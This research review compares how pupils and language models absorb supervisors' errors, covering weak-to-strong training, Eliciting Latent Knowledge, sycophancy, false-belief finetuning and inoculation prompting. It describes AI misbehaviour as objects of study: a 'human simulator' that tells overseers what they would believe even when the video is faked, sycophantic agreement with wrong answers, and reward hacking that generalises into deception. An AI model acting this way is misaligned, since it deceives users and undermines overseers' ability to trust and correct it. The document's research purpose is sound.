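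Choosing the most common answer helps only if that answer is right. When Sadler and colleagues asked pupils about a burning candle, most chose the same wrong answer. A model that learned from their answers and always gave the most likely one would get that question wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and they link this to a lack of variety in the data.

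So for both pupils and models, teachers' errors can cancel out unless the teachers share them. But the chess models learned from a huge number of players, while a pupil may hear about a topic from only one teacher, with no others to offset that teacher's misconception.

### The right concept may already be there

A pupil who has never heard of the Earth's tilt can't work it out from five statements about the seasons marked true or false. But when Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, their largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after finetuning on correct labels. Five examples are too few to teach a subject, so they probably showed the models which of their existing abilities to use.

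The same can happen when a model is better at a task than the people supervising it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to read pairs of blog posts and say which one a man had written. The five were right about 60% of the time on the test questions. A model given correct labels was right 80% of the time, but it did worse with the human labels, only 53.8% of which were correct. When Wen and colleagues had the model search for a set of labels that were consistent and easy to predict from one another, the model reached 80% without human labels, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

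The method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because it couldn't infer this preference from its general idea of a good poem.

The poems also show that copying isn't always a fault. If someone really prefers poems about the sun, a model that "corrects" their labels towards its own idea of quality has made a mistake. Ratings of chatbot answers mix preferences with judgments of fact. A developer would want the model to copy the preferences and correct the factual errors, but the label alone doesn't show which is which.

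The difference in prior knowledge is one of degree, since pupils sometimes know enough to reject a teacher's mistake and some subjects are new to a model. But a teacher usually has to help a pupil build a concept, while a weak supervisor may only have to get a strong model to use one it already has. A refutation text gives pupils an explanation they may lack, so its success with them doesn't show that a model would need the same help.

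### Two weaknesses in the weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment may be easier than the problem it stands for. They call one *pretraining leakage*. Their students had learned from text written by people, which probably included questions much like those in the tests. The small supervisor's labels therefore only had to draw out answers at a level the student had already seen. A future model might know things no person has written down, perhaps discovered through reinforcement learning, and such knowledge could be harder to draw out.

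Their experiment in which AlexNet supervised a stronger image model partly addresses this, because the stronger model was pretrained without labels. But people can easily label the images used, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond the human level.

The other weakness, *imitation saliency*, is that a human supervisor's errors may be easier for a strong model to copy than those of the small models in the experiment. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes, but teaches it much less about the mistakes small AI models make.

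Both weaknesses would make the published results too optimistic as a guide to human supervision. The second matters more for the comparison with pupils, and there is some evidence about how much models pick up human errors.

### Human misconceptions in models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version predicted seven years of bad luck.

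Lin and colleagues call such answers *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that are likely given the model's training text. A model that predicts human text better should produce more of them. The 58% figure exaggerates the problem, though, because the researchers dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Pretrained models now seem to improve with size too, but training them further to be truthful and helpful still makes a large difference.

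Some high scores on the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may mean little. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, but found that models scored similarly on both versions.

More recent comparisons with people have had mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people were more likely than models to believe such myths, which include the idea that handwriting reveals personality. But in *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), models answered 44.8% of questions about autism incorrectly, compared with 36.2% for people. The models still did better than people on some widely debunked myths, such as that screen use causes autism. Models may have seen many refutations of famous myths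 but few of obscure ones.

The best comparison with pupils comes from Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*. They gave Llama and Qwen models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that pupils had already answered. Each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the pupils' most common wrong answer a third of the time. When the models were wrong, they picked that answer 49% to 59% of the time.

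This fits the worry about imitation saliency, but the models may not have learned these mistakes from people. A wrong option worded much like the right one could mislead both pupils and models. The probabilities the models gave to wrong options were also only moderately correlated with how often pupils chose them (0.28 to 0.37). The correlation was weaker when the researchers scored each answer's text separately.

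### A model that reports what people would think

A model that predicts people well could learn to tell them what they would conclude anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI operates a building full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. People watch the diamond through a camera and train the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there.

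Christiano and colleagues describe two ways it might learn to answer. A *direct translator* reports what the AI's own information implies. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| | Diamond is safe | Thief takes it in plain view | Thief takes it and fakes the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |
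| Direct translator | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Human simulator | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If people train the AI only on cases they understand, like the first two, both kinds of answer earn full marks. The answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when they most need an honest answer.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 980. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the simulator.

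*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Another model could behave exactly like an honest one in training and afterwards give whatever answers people would judge true. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of a model.

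Reporting its own information may be simpler for a model than simulating a person, which is one reason for optimism. Christiano and colleagues consider ways to make training favour the simpler approach, but find cases in which each could fail. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so one that fails their test might still usually work. The weak-to-strong experiments also show that students don't always imitate their supervisors, though this is less reassuring for human supervisors because of imitation saliency.

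A pupil who writes what the examiner wants to read is behaving like a human simulator. Researchers can often detect this in pupils by asking again in private or by setting a practical task, as Corriveau and Harris did with the bridge. A human simulator would give the same answer in private, because it has learned to answer every question that way. A practical task might work better, since the AI would still need to use its own information to complete it.

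### Knowing whom to trust

A pupil's trust in a teacher affects how much a mistaken lesson changes the pupil's mind, as in the Bayesian calculation. Ordinary finetuning makes no such adjustment for trust. *REALM* (2026) notes that it treats all labels as equally reliable, whoever provided them, so the model absorbs the errors of the least expert annotators. Its alternative assigns each annotator an expertise between 0 and 1, the probability that their label is correct. This is the same quantity as *r*, the pupil's estimate of the teacher's reliability.

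Some models can recognise an inexperienced writer without being told. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could match three answers to their authors, one of whom was 17. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. The other three did about as well as guessing or worse, while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%.

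Recognising that a writer is young is different from judging whether the writer is right, or from giving the writer's labels less weight in training. The experiment didn't test whether training gave those labels less weight. Four-year-olds, by contrast, used two speakers' past accuracy to decide whose new words to accept.

### Rewards for agreeing

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's view even when the view is wrong. In a simulated educational setting, *Check My Work?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 switched to an answer suggested by the user on 6% of all questions, and that the answer probabilities of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano shifted a long way towards users' suggestions. The 6% rate is modest, but a pupil who asks a chatbot to check homework may be suggesting a misconception, and agreement would reinforce it.

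An experiment by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, shows how rewards can sustain sycophancy. They gave a small Qwen model one-digit sums with a user's answers, and it had to say whether each answer was correct. The rewards depended on *s*, which stood for how suggestible the rater was:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
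| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range were equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer would get an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it. Agreeing with a right answer always gets a higher reward than rejecting it. So if a model has no information about *s*, it can agree every time without lowering its average reward.

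Harris and colleagues told one group of models how suggestible the rater was (*s*) for each question. When told after training that the rater was not suggestible at all, a setting they had never seen, these models agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for models trained without this information. Randomly shuffled values of *s* made no difference, so the models must have used the information itself. But three of the nine training runs failed to reduce sycophancy, and the task was extremely simple. The model had agreed with 47.4% of wrong sums before this training, so the rewards hadn't created the habit.

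Four-year-olds went along with a majority much less often when they answered privately than when they answered aloud, so young children seem to need less help than models to tell when agreement is called for. The comparison is only partial, because a child can agree once to be polite and then forget it. Rewarding a model for agreeing during training changes the model, which may then agree with other users too.

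### What survives beneath the answer

Adults who know that the Earth orbits the Sun still seem to keep the old idea that the Sun orbits the Earth. The models that Burns and colleagues finetuned on weak labels instead kept correct information while sometimes giving wrong answers. The children who agreed with adults about the lines and then chose the right strip for the bridge are a closer match to these models.

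The evidence also differs in kind. The adults' slower answers suggest that the old idea was interfering. Burns and colleagues' classifier shows only that researchers who already had correct labels could find the information, and a model might never use it in answering. Harris and colleagues' results are more convincing evidence that their trained model could use knowledge it didn't always show. In the six runs that worked, a description of the rater was enough to make the same model correct more sums.

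### An experiment that would test the comparison

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-graders (about eight or nine years old) supervise the strongest available models. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Wen and colleagues' study comes close because it used human labels that were worse than the model's own judgment. But it had only five labellers, all adults, and the researchers put 48 of their labels in the model's instructions instead of finetuning the model on them. The chess models did learn from the moves of weaker human players, but they had no earlier knowledge of chess.

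A fuller experiment would give people and models the same faulty lessons. Children could answer science questions that people are known to get wrong in the same way, such as the one about the candle. If 100 children answered 50 questions each, they would produce 5,000 labels. The researchers would then make two more sets of labels with the same number of errors on each topic. The errors would be random in one set and follow an invented misconception in the other.

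To separate the effect of prior knowledge from other differences between people and models, the researchers would need four groups of learners:

| | Already knows the subject | Doesn't know the subject |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults who have studied it | Pupils who haven't |
| Models | A model pretrained on ordinary text | A similar model whose pretraining text left the subject out |

The researchers would divide each group among the three sets of labels, so that each learner saw only one set. They would test every learner beforehand, and again afterwards on new questions, with the people answering in private. They would also have to correct the pupils' new misconceptions at the end.

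If prior knowledge is the main difference between pupils and models, the informed adults should resemble the ordinary model, and the beginners should resemble the model trained without the subject. If the ordinary model copied the children's misconceptions more readily than it copied the invented one, that would support the worry about imitation saliency. The uninformed model would be the hardest to obtain, because someone would have to remove every mention of the subject, even in passing, from the pretraining text and then pretrain a model from scratch.

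## Does warning a model that its lesson is wrong protect it?

When a model is finetuned on text that contains a false claim, adding a warning that the claim is false does almost nothing to protect the model. The same warning usually works when the text is in the model's prompt. It also works for people, who rarely come away from a refutation text believing the misconception it repeats. In finetuning, an instruction to make the mistake often protects the model much better than a warning does.

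### Training on claims marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated varied documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the story was false and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of a large Qwen model on each claim's documents.

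To measure belief, the researchers asked 50 questions about each claim and counted how often the model answered as if it were true. Some questions were open-ended and others were fill-in-the-blank. Some challenged the model, to check that it wasn't just parroting the documents.

| What the model saw | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
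| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings and a specific correction | 39.9% |
| Finetuning on documents that deny the claim in its own sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Documents without warnings raised belief by 89.9 percentage points, and the warnings prevented only 3.8 points of that rise, about 4%. Reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. A specific correction, such as stating that Noah Lyles won the race, prevented a little over half of the rise. It helped least with the more plausible claims.

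Denying the claim within its own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked far better. For this test the researchers wrote new documents that described the claim as a myth throughout, so the position of "not" wasn't the only change. The 7% belief rate came from a claim that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when asked openly, but still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model on the words related to dentistry, so the model had probably just learned to associate those words with his name.

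Other kinds of label failed too. A smaller Qwen model learned from documents that labeled the claim as fictional, as 3% likely to be true, or as coming from an unreliable source. Its average belief rose from 12% to over 97% with every type of label. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 also came to believe claims that their training documents marked as false.

The researchers also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. One Qwen model misbehaved about as often after this training as it did after training on the same conversations without warnings, but this was not true of every model.

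### Why training passes over the warning

Finetuning on a document trains a model to predict each word from the words before it. If the document warns that a story is false and then tells it, the model still has to learn to predict the story's words. It could do this by learning that Sheeran won the race, or by learning that certain documents falsely say he did.

Mayne and colleagues tested which of these the training favours, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they mixed the documents with 150 questions about the claim, paired with the original model's answers, all of which denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the claim. Its prediction error on new documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the questions. In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued training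 on the documents, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

The model could therefore represent the claim as false and predict the documents just as well, but further training moved it away from that solution. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. They don't explain the bias, but suggest one reason may be that pretraining contains few documents that present a story at length but label it false, so models have never learned how to learn from them. A small attempt to teach models to do so had mixed or negative results.

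Models can also mishandle negation in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Long, explicit warnings in a prompt are presumably harder to miss than a single "not".

### Warnings before and after the lesson

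After finetuning models on false claims, Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced belief in most of the 24 claims tested, whereas refutation texts, which also correct a false lesson afterwards, often work for pupils. The models also tended to keep to their claims when another model argued against them for four turns, and sometimes tried to persuade it. They gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge more easily.

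Reasoning at length didn't help much either. When a Qwen model did this, it changed its position in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450 °F noted that 350 °F was common advice, then decided that 450 °F was best. Like the reader of a refutation text, it had both the wrong temperature and the right one in front of it.

Preparing a model in advance has had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to earn rewards without doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes misbehave in unrelated situations too, for example by deceiving people. To try to prevent this wider misbehavior, the researchers first finetuned a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws.

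The model seemed to accept the message and defended it in debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. This time, learning to cheat did make the model give more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at least with the amount of training they used, documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, but their results show that a model can pass tests of a belief without applying it as intended when it learns something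 else.

### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to discount a source if the training data give them a reason to. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They finetuned a model on questions and answers about each alias, and on definitions saying who the alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first string always fitted the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first string said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

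The model then learned from new definitions, some carrying one string and some the other, without any questions or answers. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model learned from each source in the second. The effect was small, but it became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

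The model could also rely too heavily on a source. When the strings indicated reliability correctly 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source. A pupil can likewise believe a good teacher's errors. On one test, definitions with a string the model had never seen before worked better than those with the reliable string, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

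In another version, the researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" instead of meaningless strings. The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when asked about facts such as where the person had lived. The ordinary meaning of "not" therefore had only a limited effect on what the model learned.

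These findings are consistent with the failure of warnings in Mayne and colleagues' *Negation Neglect*. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had seen many cases in which one string went with definitions that didn't fit the answers, so using the strings helped it predict the training data. In *Negation Neglect*, nothing in the main training data made the warnings useful in this way. Slocum and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether their documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Models may be able to learn which sources to trust, but they don't seem to apply what they learn to every sign of reliability that a person would notice.

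### Asking for the mistake

Inoculation prompting does the opposite of warning the model. During training, the developer adds an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model replied in English but still often used capitals.

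Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The usual training formula shows why this could happen. If the model gives the next word in the training text a probability of *p*, the push to raise that word's score is

push = 1 − p

Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push towards that word falls from 0.98 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original strength. The instruction isn't about capitals, so the push towards them remains strong.

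The instruction has to describe the behaviour, though it can do so indirectly. In an experiment with insecure computer code, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the errors didn't protect the model. But after Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" also inoculated it against Spanish.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on flawed training data. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned from programs that passed the test in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than it did after ordinary training. In another, a Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive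 and the others were not. Asking the model during training to rate reviews that mentioned ambience higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to this misleading pattern.

Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave more protection, but small changes in wording could matter a lot. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that some instructions fail to produce the unwanted behaviour at all, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

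Inoculation doesn't erase what the model has learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but did so almost every time with the original one. Several also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that negating the training instruction often still brought out the bad behaviour. The models had apparently tied the behaviour to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

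### Why a request can work where a warning fails

On this explanation, a label protects a model if it reduces what the model has to learn from the text that follows, and whether the label describes that text as true or false matters less. The instruction "You always speak in Spanish" makes Spanish words likely straight away, so the model has less to learn from Spanish text. The label "This story is false" doesn't indicate which story comes next, so the model still has to learn to predict it.

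Two other results are consistent with this. In a short follow-up experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the response, which contained a whole document about the claim. The model didn't come to believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues began each training conversation with an instruction in which they described the false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true.

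Slocum and colleagues instead think they got their result because the model learned the claims as part of a role, which left its normal way of answering unchanged. The follow-up experiment suggests that a role may not be necessary, since a description of the claim was enough. But the simpler explanation does not easily account for another of their results. When they put a summary of the false claims at the top of each document and identified which parts were false, this reduced belief only in the most outlandish claims, even though it should have made the rest of the document easier to predict. The model may have learned the claims from the summary itself, since the summary was part of the document.

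Researchers could separate these explanations by finetuning one model on the same false documents with different introductions. Some introductions would warn that the claim is false, some would describe it neutrally, and others would ask the model to pretend it is true. The model would need to see the introductions without being trained to produce them. If predictability is what matters, the neutral description should protect the model about as well as the request to pretend.

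### From invented facts to a supervisor's labels

A refutation text works by getting the reader to compare a false account with the correct one. A model can often make that comparison when the text is in its prompt, but finetuning on the same text doesn't ensure that it will. In finetuning, the correct account helped more than the other parts of the text, cutting the rise in belief in the false account by more than half. A developer can't supply the correct account for a weak supervisor's mistakes without knowing the right answers.

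Invented facts differ from weak labels in other ways too. Mayne and colleagues' models saw many documents about one claim that the researchers knew to be false. A weak supervisor gives short answers to many different questions, most of them usually right, and the developer doesn't know which are wrong. If the developer did know, correcting or deleting those labels would be simpler than attaching warnings. The strong student also sees each particular mistake far less often, so it may be less likely to absorb it as a fact, and the greater danger is that it learns the pattern behind the mistakes.

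Inoculation prompting is more promising here because it requires only a description of the pattern. If human raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, the training prompts could include an instruction to be overconfident. The restaurant experiment is the closest test of this idea, but its individual ratings weren't wrong; the researchers created the misleading pattern by choosing which reviews to include. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on wrong trivia answers, with an instruction to give wrong answers, but they measured whether the models later misbehaved more widely, not whether they still got trivia wrong.

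None of these experiments trained a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. One could try inoculation in that setting by telling the student during training to answer as a smaller model would. This should work best if the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes, which is also when it is most likely to copy them. But the instruction would make the supervisor's correct answers less surprising too, so the student might learn less from them. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, where inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals.

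The developer also has to identify the right pattern. Wichers and colleagues' instructions gave much less protection when they named food or shoe size instead of ambience. For biases that nobody has noticed, developers need methods that don't require a description of the error, such as Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which trains a student to be more confident in its own answers.

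## Which changes to training or supervision reduce copying?

Weak labels alone don't show which of them are wrong, so a method that reduces copying needs another source of information, such as the student's own knowledge, another supervisor or a few verified answers. Each method tends to fail when that source is wrong too.

### Giving weight to the student's own answer

The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues devised relies on what the student already knows. On a yes/no question, it has the same effect as replacing the weak label with a mixture:

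target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes". The student's answer counts as 1 if it leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no, and α sets how much weight that answer gets.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Ordinary training pulls the student from 0.9 towards 0.3. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student's distance from the target drops from 0.6 to 0.075, and because the pull is proportional to that distance, it drops to an eighth of its former strength.

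By the same arithmetic, the method can entrench a student's own mistakes. A student that is only 60% sure of "yes" also gets a target of 0.825, so training makes it more confident, even if the supervisor was right to say no. With α at 0.75, the target for a student that leans towards yes can't fall below 0.75, even if the supervisor is certain the answer is no.

Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to give the student time to learn from the labels what the task was. They also set the cut-off between yes and no so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes, because otherwise the student could become confident by answering yes to everything. Setting the cut-off this way requires a rough idea of how many answers should be yes, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

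On the language questions, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mostly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain finetuning. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, on datasets where larger models scored lower than smaller ones even with correct labels.

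EleutherAI found weaker support for the confidence loss with its eight-billion-parameter student. The loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). The original experiment also found little effect at these model sizes, so EleutherAI's result does not test the large gain found for the largest students.

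EleutherAI also had a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, with no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would settle on whatever concept it learns most readily, even if that concept is unrelated to the task.

A teacher who tells pupils to trust their own reasoning takes a similar risk. The advice should help pupils who already have the right concept. But pupils with a misconception can be very sure of it, and Versteeg and colleagues found that people corrected their mistakes less often when they were confident than when they were unsure. Advice that makes these pupils more confident could therefore make them harder to teach.

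### A chain of teachers

When a very small model supervises a very large one on chess puzzles, PGR is close to zero. Burns and colleagues tried adding two models of intermediate size. The small model labelled puzzles to train the first, which labelled fresh puzzles to train the second, which then labelled puzzles for the final student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students. The same approach brought only small gains on language questions and none on reward modelling.

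A chain of successively larger models is worth building only on tasks where short steps recover a much larger share of the gap than one long step. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, and three successively larger models would solve 55%, 70% and 85% if they learned from correct answers. With a PGR of 0.4 in each round, the students score 46%, 55.6% and 67.4%. Training the largest model directly from the original supervisor, with a PGR of 0.1, would reach only 44.5%. But on language questions, large students often recovered half the gap in one step. With the same starting scores, direct training would then reach 62.5%, and three rounds with a PGR of 0.3 would do no better.

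The chess experiments also show that finetuning with a weak supervisor can make a model worse. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before any finetuning.

When each model in a chain trains the next, a mistake that one student adopts becomes part of the next student's labels. Schools have no close equivalent, because a teacher normally knows more than the pupil at every stage. Language passed down a family is more similar. Simon used his parents' wrong handshape for vehicles more consistently than they did, so a child who learned only from Simon would have seen the right one even less often.

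### Meeting the material before the labels

Burns and colleagues improved results on reward modelling, the task with the poorest results, by first finetuning the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred. They then trained it on the weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the strong ceiling model the same preparation. When they also stopped training at the best point, which they could find only by using the correct labels, PGR reached about 30–40%.

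Their explanation is that the preparation makes the relevant distinctions more prominent inside the model, so the model has less to learn from the labels. But people or stronger models may have written some of the answers, and the student could have learned from those what a good answer looks like. A developer supervising a model that had surpassed human experts would have no such examples.

Pupils who read about a topic before a lesson may also be harder to mislead, since prior knowledge makes a false claim less believable. But their reading has to be mostly accurate. The model's reading mixed good and bad answers without marking which was which, and a pupil who prepared from similar material could easily pick up a misconception before the lesson.

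### Choosing among several supervisors

A supervisor can also be asked to label data unlike the data it was trained on, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, a student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. The usual finding that students outperform their supervisors therefore depends partly on the supervisor having been trained on the kind of data it labels.

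Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much to rely on each. With three supervisors, the target for each question is

target = θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + θ₃g₃

where the g's are the supervisors' answers and the weights θ add up to 1. Training begins with equal weights and uses only questions on which all the supervisors agree. It then moves to the full set and alternates between two adjustments, one that brings the student closer to the target and one that changes the weights to bring the target closer to the student.

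Suppose the student gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the three supervisors give it 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal weights, the target is 0.5. Shifting weight to the supervisor at 0.8 moves the target closer to the student's 0.9. If the student has already learned something true, that supervisor is probably the most accurate. If the student has learned nothing yet, the weight goes to whichever supervisor matches its initial guesses, which is why RAVEN starts with the easy questions. In most runs, RAVEN gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct answers to go by.

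Jeon and colleagues compared RAVEN with other methods on ordinary photographs and on three sets of images, such as tissue slides from other hospitals, that differed from the supervisors' training data.

| Method | PGR on ordinary photographs | Average PGR on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 61% | 2% |
| Confidence loss | 68% | 3% |
| Chain of teachers | 55% | 7% |
| Equal average of three supervisors | 62% | 10% |
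| RAVEN with three supervisors | 66% | 16% |

On ordinary photographs, the confidence loss did slightly better than RAVEN with a single supervisor, but it hardly helped on unfamiliar images. RAVEN did best on those, though more than half of its advantage over plain finetuning came from having three supervisors. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over equal averaging, which is the rise from 10% to 16%. Even with RAVEN, students averaged about 52% correct on unfamiliar images, compared with 84% for the same model trained on correct labels.

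On one set of product reviews, PGR was 11% with plain finetuning and 75% with RAVEN. The supervisor and the strong ceiling were only four percentage points apart on this task, so the difference is about 2.5 more correct answers per hundred.

RAVEN resembles the four-year-olds who accepted new words from whichever speaker had named familiar objects correctly. Both use questions they can already answer to decide whom to trust on the rest. But the children knew what a ball was, whereas RAVEN starts from questions on which its supervisors merely agree. If all three supervisors make the same mistake, weighting them differently can't remove it, as long as the weights add up to 1.

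The supervisors in the main experiments may have shared mistakes, because they differed only in their random starting points. Jeon and colleagues also tried supervisors with different designs or different training data. RAVEN still performed best, with an average PGR of about 10% on unfamiliar images in each case.

Li and Cai argue that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, more accurate supervisors generally produced more accurate students. But those supervisors were so similar that they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, which would leave accuracy as the main difference between them.

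### Discarding doubtful labels

A developer could instead throw out the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. EleutherAI removed the 10% of labels that conflicted most with predictions drawn from the strong model's internal activity, and got worse results than with plain finetuning.

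Removing isolated mistakes probably helps little, because a student already filters them out, and it leaves less data to train on. The harmful mistakes follow a pattern, and the supervisor may be confident about them.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, sort labels in a more elaborate way. They train a model to judge single steps in reasoning about biology, for example about whether suppressing one gene affects another. Several weak supervisors mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority decides the label. Each label then gets a score for agreement:

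agreement score = 1 − variance of the supervisors' marks

With four supervisors, a unanimous label gets an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split about 0.81, and an even split 0.75. A second score averages this agreement over the 20 most similar steps. The two scores divide the labels into four groups, according to whether supervisors agree about the step itself and whether they agree about similar steps.

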